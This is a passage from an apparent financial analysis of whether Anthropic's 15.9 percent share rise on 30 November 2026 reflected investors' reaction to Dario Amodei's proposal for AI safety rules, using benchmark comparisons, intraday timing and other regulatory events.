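The waiting period would probably cost shareholders more than the audits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a similar delay of 126 days for superintelligence, but they use a model from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so the two estimates are not independent. Postponing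 all of Anthropic's future profits by 126 days would lower the company's value by about 3.5 percent at a 10 percent cost of capital. The true loss should be smaller, because Anthropic already earns money from existing models.

Investors had also heard much of the plan before. In June Amodei called for binding regulation, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous deployments. In September his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities and proposed embedded evaluators. The main news in November was the waiting period and Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reported that Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, expected no material effect on revenue unless the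 delays grew longer and thought investors had already priced in short ones.

### Anthropic's return compared with other shares

Anthropic's shares are so new that their abnormal return is calculated as their return minus a benchmark's, and the result depends heavily on the benchmark chosen. The figures for Alphabet and the semiconductor index come from TMTPost's *美股收评：三大指数集体收涨，Anthropic涨近16%* (2026), a Chinese market report, and the others come from EconoTimes.

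| Comparison | Return on 30 November | Anthropic's return minus comparison |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.6% | 15.2 points |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.5% | 14.4 points |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | 2.7% | 13.1 points |
| Alphabet | Over 7% | Under 9 points |
| Four data storage companies, average | 8.2% | 7.7 points |

The S&P 500 is the usual benchmark, but it includes banks, supermarkets and oil companies that have little to do with AI. The storage companies were among the day's biggest winners, so choosing them as the benchmark afterwards makes Anthropic's rise look more ordinary than it was. A fair estimate of Anthropic's abnormal return is probably between 9 and 15 percent.

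Technology shares were recovering from a bad November, in which Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had lost more than a quarter of its value. Before Amodei published the plan, Anthropic had already risen 10.98 percent on Friday 27 November, the previous trading day, while the Nasdaq rose 2.31 percent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026).

Shares in other AI companies also rose over the same period. Moadel (2026) reports in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* that CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent computing power to AI developers, gained 23 and 18 percent in the week to 2 December, while Anthropic gained 34 percent. Safety audits of Anthropic would bring little benefit to either company, and slower AI development might hurt both.

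### How unusual the rise was

Anthropic was only on its seventh day of trading on 30 November. Based on closing prices, its shares fell about 8 percent on 20 November and rose about 11 percent on 27 November, 4 percent on 1 December and 1 percent on 2 December. The standard deviation of these four daily returns is about 8 percent, several times what one would expect from a large, established company. The shares also lost about 7 percent in total over the three days from 23 to 25 November.

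By the usual rule of two standard deviations, a move would have to exceed 16 percent to count as unusual, and the highest estimate in the table is 15.2 percent. The rule also needs a reliable estimate of the standard deviation, and four days are far too few to give one. Allowing for the small sample raises the threshold above 25 percent. On 3 December the shares rose another 9 percent by late morning, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026), so large moves were not confined to the day of the essay.

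The small number of shares on the market may explain some of this volatility. The public offering sold 980 million of about 13.1 billion shares, or 7 percent. Many employees and early investors can't sell until their lock-up agreements expire, after 180 days according to Moadel. Until then, a fairly small group of buyers can move the price sharply, and pessimists may struggle to borrow shares to bet against the company. The exchange operator CME Group plans to launch futures on Anthropic's shares on 21 December, which should make such bets easier.

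### When the shares rose, and what else happened

The timing of the rise helps a little. The shares closed at about $91.88 on Friday. They then opened at $96.63 and were at $102.32 in the early afternoon, according to EconoTimes, and closed at $106.45, according to TMTPost.

| Period on 30 November | Gain per share | Share of the day's rise |
|---|---|---|
| Before the market opened | $4.75 | 33% |
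| Opening to about 1:30 p.m. | $5.69 | 39% |
| About 1:30 p.m. to the close | $4.13 | 28% |

The Straits Times published *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) at 11:25 a.m. New York time. If Amodei published the essay after trading began at 9:30, at least a third of the rise came before anyone outside the company could have read it. If he published it earlier, investors could have been reacting to it when the market opened. More than a quarter of the rise came hours after the first reports, which is late for a reaction to news about such a closely watched company.

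Investors had other reasons to buy that day. MarketWatch notes that they were expecting a cybersecurity announcement from Anthropic, and the company published papers on cryptography the same day. Two security companies, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, rose 11 and 10 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St., so investors may have been excited about the whole field. The same outlet reported that Morgan Stanley's strategist had said the stock market's correction was over. EconoTimes' *Wedbush Initiates Anthropic Coverage With Outperform Rating, Sets $120 Target* (2026) reported that Wedbush had begun covering Anthropic, with a price target of $120. Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, had cut the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to a Financial Times report cited by MarketWatch.

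### Why the proposal cannot explain most of the rise

An abnormal return of 15.2 percent on 13.1 billion shares is worth about $183 billion. The highest audit bill estimated earlier would cost shareholders at most $1 billion, so even news that Anthropic would never have to pay for an audit could not have caused a rise this large.

An essay can also only make a law more likely, so the shares should move by only a fraction of the law's full effect. Suppose the essay raised the chance of such a law from 20 to 30 percent, which is generous for a plan that no member of Congress had introduced as a bill. The law would then have to increase Anthropic's value by 150 percent to explain a 15 percent rise in the shares. If the essay raised the chance from 20 to 70 percent, the law would still have to increase Anthropic's value by 30 percent.

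A law could add that much only by removing an enormous risk. The hypothetical developer's profit grows by 5 percent a year. If a disaster would destroy 30 percent of the company's value, the yearly chance of that disaster would have to fall by almost 4 percentage points for the value to rise by 30 percent. Some people think the danger is that great, but investors who agreed would probably not have bought the shares at $83 two weeks earlier.

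A negative reaction would also have been hard to see. If the law would lower Anthropic's value by 3.5 percent and the essay made the law 10 percentage points more likely, the essay should have lowered the company's value by 0.35 percent, or about $4 billion. No one could detect an effect that small on a day when the shares rose by almost 16 percent.

### Four explanations

Investors could have had several views of the proposal, and each would lead to a different pattern of share prices.

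| Explanation | Anthropic | Other frontier developers | Chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rise was a coincidence | Rises on other news | Move on their own news | Rise in a general recovery |
| The rules would hurt rivals more | Rises | Fall | Fall if development slows |
| The rules would prevent disasters or harsher intervention | Rises | Rise | Unclear |
| Investors expect no law | Little reaction to the plan | Little reaction | Little reaction |
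| **What happened** | Up 15.9% | Alphabet up over 7% | Index up 2.7% |

A law would give Anthropic some advantage by making its competitors wait too, but the advantage would be small. On the earlier estimates, it would save Anthropic at most $1.3 billion for each six-week delay, or about 0.1 percent of the company's value. The idea that Anthropic wants rules to entrench itself is still popular, and Axios predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would bring new accusations of this kind.

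Alphabet's rise doesn't fit this explanation well, because Google is one of the rivals that the rules should hurt. Google owns shares in Anthropic, but not enough to explain a 7 percent gain. If it owned a tenth of Anthropic, its stake would have gained about $19 billion that day, or 0.5 percent of Alphabet's $4 trillion value. Chinese developers would also escape an American law and should benefit from it, yet an index of Chinese companies listed in the United States fell 1.3 percent. This is weaker evidence, because the index includes many companies that don't develop AI.

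Alphabet and Anthropic both rose, as they should have if investors thought the rules would make AI safer for everyone. Anthropic could also gain from a defined procedure for blocking models, because the government had shut down two of its models in June with almost no warning. But the expected loss from that shutdown, calculated earlier from FutureSearch's forecasts, was about $9 billion, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's value. Removing a similar risk entirely would therefore explain only a small part of Anthropic's rise, and Amodei's plan would not remove it, because the government would gain broader powers to block models.

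Chipmakers' shares rose, which best fits the possibility that investors expect no law. A credible threat of strict limits should have lowered the shares, because developers that train frontier models more slowly would probably need fewer chips for a while. Alternatively, investors might have expected a law but thought it would barely reduce spending on chips, since companies could use them to serve customers during the waiting periods.

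The evidence best fits a large rise for other reasons and a reaction to the proposal too small to detect. The record close makes it less plausible that investors regard federal safety rules as a disaster for Anthropic, because they are unlikely to have pushed the shares that high if the essay had convinced them that a ruinous law was coming. The proposal could still have lowered the price by a few percent, with larger gains from other causes offsetting the loss.

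The easiest way to improve on this would be to use minute-by-minute prices. If Anthropic's price jumped within minutes of the essay's publication while cybersecurity and chip shares did not move, coincidence would be much less likely. A surprise vote in Congress would provide an even better test, because it would change the chance of a law by more than an essay can. Anthropic's return could then be compared with those of rivals that have done less to prepare for such rules.

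### Other dates

Several other events changed the prospects for AI rules, but most came before Anthropic listed its shares.

| Date | Event | What was new to investors | Anthropic's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | California would not regulate that year | Not listed |
| Early July 2026 | Pritzker signs SB 315, the Illinois audit law | Little, if they already expected the signature | Not listed |
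| 23 July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Detailed terms, with passage still distant | Not listed |
| 12 November 2026 | Nonprofits sue to halt frontier development | A small chance of a court order | Not listed |
| 24 November 2026 | Axios reports staff fears that internal models are unsafe to release | Possible long delays | Down 7% from 20 to 25 November |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei publishes his plan | Waiting period and delayed pretraining | Up 15.9% |

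The veto of SB 1047 is the most promising of the early dates for detecting a reaction, because Newsom had not said what he would do. He announced the veto on a Sunday, and the next day Alphabet rose by about 1.2 percent, Meta by 0.9 percent and Microsoft by 0.5 percent, while the S&P 500 rose by 0.4 percent. The three companies beat the market by an average of about half a percentage point. One would expect a gain if investors disliked the bill, but shares like these often differ from the market by more than that on a day without important news.

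Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Anthropic's shares fell by about 7 percent over the three trading days around the report. This is weak evidence of how investors react to news of danger rather than regulation, because the fall was well within the ordinary range. With a daily standard deviation of 8 percent, a typical three-day move is about 14 percent (8 × √3). Technology shares were also weak that month.

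The lawsuit of 12 November had the most drastic aim, but its effect on share prices depends on its chance of success. If a court-ordered halt would destroy 80 percent of a developer's value and investors gave the suit a 0.1 percent chance of success, the shares should fall by 0.08 percent.

The Assure Act of 7 December came after Anthropic's listing, so it is a more direct test than the earlier California bill. But a week before, Amodei had endorsed embedded evaluators and said that states should be free to pass stricter rules than Congress. Investors therefore had little reason to be surprised that a Californian legislator wanted embedded evaluators. They could still learn about the cost of California's version from its details, such as the powers that evaluators and state officials would have.

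Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta give weak signals on all these dates because most of their profits come from other businesses. Suppose frontier AI makes up 20 percent of a company's value, a law would reduce the value of that part by 5 percent, and an event makes the law 10 percentage points more likely. The company's shares should fall by

0.20 × 5% × 0.10 = 0.1%.

If the company's shares normally vary by 1.5 percent a day after subtracting the market's return, a researcher would need about 900 such events to detect the effect reliably. There have been perhaps a dozen. Adding more companies would help little, as in the Sarbanes-Oxley studies.

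Some rules could both help and hurt these companies. Microsoft, for example, owns part of OpenAI and sells computing power to other developers. A rule that slowed OpenAI could hurt Microsoft's investment but might help Microsoft's own models. So a return near zero could mean that investors expect no effect, or that they expect two large effects to cancel out.

### Studies of AI regulation

Researchers can learn more when a rule takes effect suddenly in one country. In spring 2023 the Italian data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew it from Italy for about four weeks. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI returned about 9 percent less than those whose work was less exposed.

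That is a surprisingly large effect for a temporary ban on one product that had been on the market for four months. Investors may have feared a permanent ban, or the exposed companies may have differed from the others in other ways that affected their share prices that spring. The study measures the loss to companies that might use AI, not to the company that makes it. If its estimate is roughly right, much of the cost of blocking a model could fall on customers and would not show up in the developer's share price.

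The European Union's AI Act is much harder to study this way. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, negotiators reached a deal late on Friday 8 December 2023, and it took effect in stages from August 2024. The requirements for general-purpose models were added during the negotiations, so investors learned about them gradually. Even the day of the deal is a poor event date for Alphabet, because Google had launched its Gemini model two days earlier and a week-long window would include both events.

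The Act also covers thousands of companies that use AI for tasks such as hiring and lending. Their average share return would mostly reflect the rules on those uses, so it would be a poor measure of the cost of testing a frontier model for catastrophic risks.

### Bonds, insurance and prediction markets

Other prices could isolate the risk of a disaster better than shares can, though none yet provides a clean price for AI safety regulation.

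Bondholders receive fixed payments and gain little if a company does extremely well, so a bond's yield depends more on the chance that the company does badly. If a disaster that would bankrupt a developer has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year, and bondholders would lose 60 percent of their money, they should demand about 0.3 percentage points of extra yield. A law that halved the chance of disaster should lower the yield by 0.15 points, whatever investors thought about the developer's growth. The test works only for a company that depends on AI. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could probably keep paying their lenders from other businesses if their AI models failed.

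Insurance could show the value of an audit most directly, because an insurer could quote the same developer one premium with an audit and another without. If an audit lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, the expected cost of the policy would fall by $2 million, which equals the auditor's fee in the middle estimate. But Anthropic warns that a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. The premium for a policy with a $1 billion limit would therefore reflect the risk of ordinary accidents but almost none of the losses that audits are mainly meant to prevent.

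Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, could supply the missing probabilities. If a contract on a federal audit law rises from 20 to 30 cents after a committee vote, and Anthropic's abnormal return that day is –0.4 percent, the implied effect of the law is a loss of 4 percent (0.4 ÷ 0.10). Averaging over many such days would reduce the influence of unrelated news.

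The method fails when the same event moves each price for a different reason. If an AI model caused a serious accident, the contract would probably rise because Congress would be more likely to act, while Anthropic's shares fell because the accident frightened customers. A researcher who ignored the accident would attribute the fall in shares to the law, much as the WorldCom fraud may have distorted the estimates for Sarbanes-Oxley. Days with committee votes, court rulings or vetoes are safer, because they can change the chance of a law without changing how dangerous the models are.
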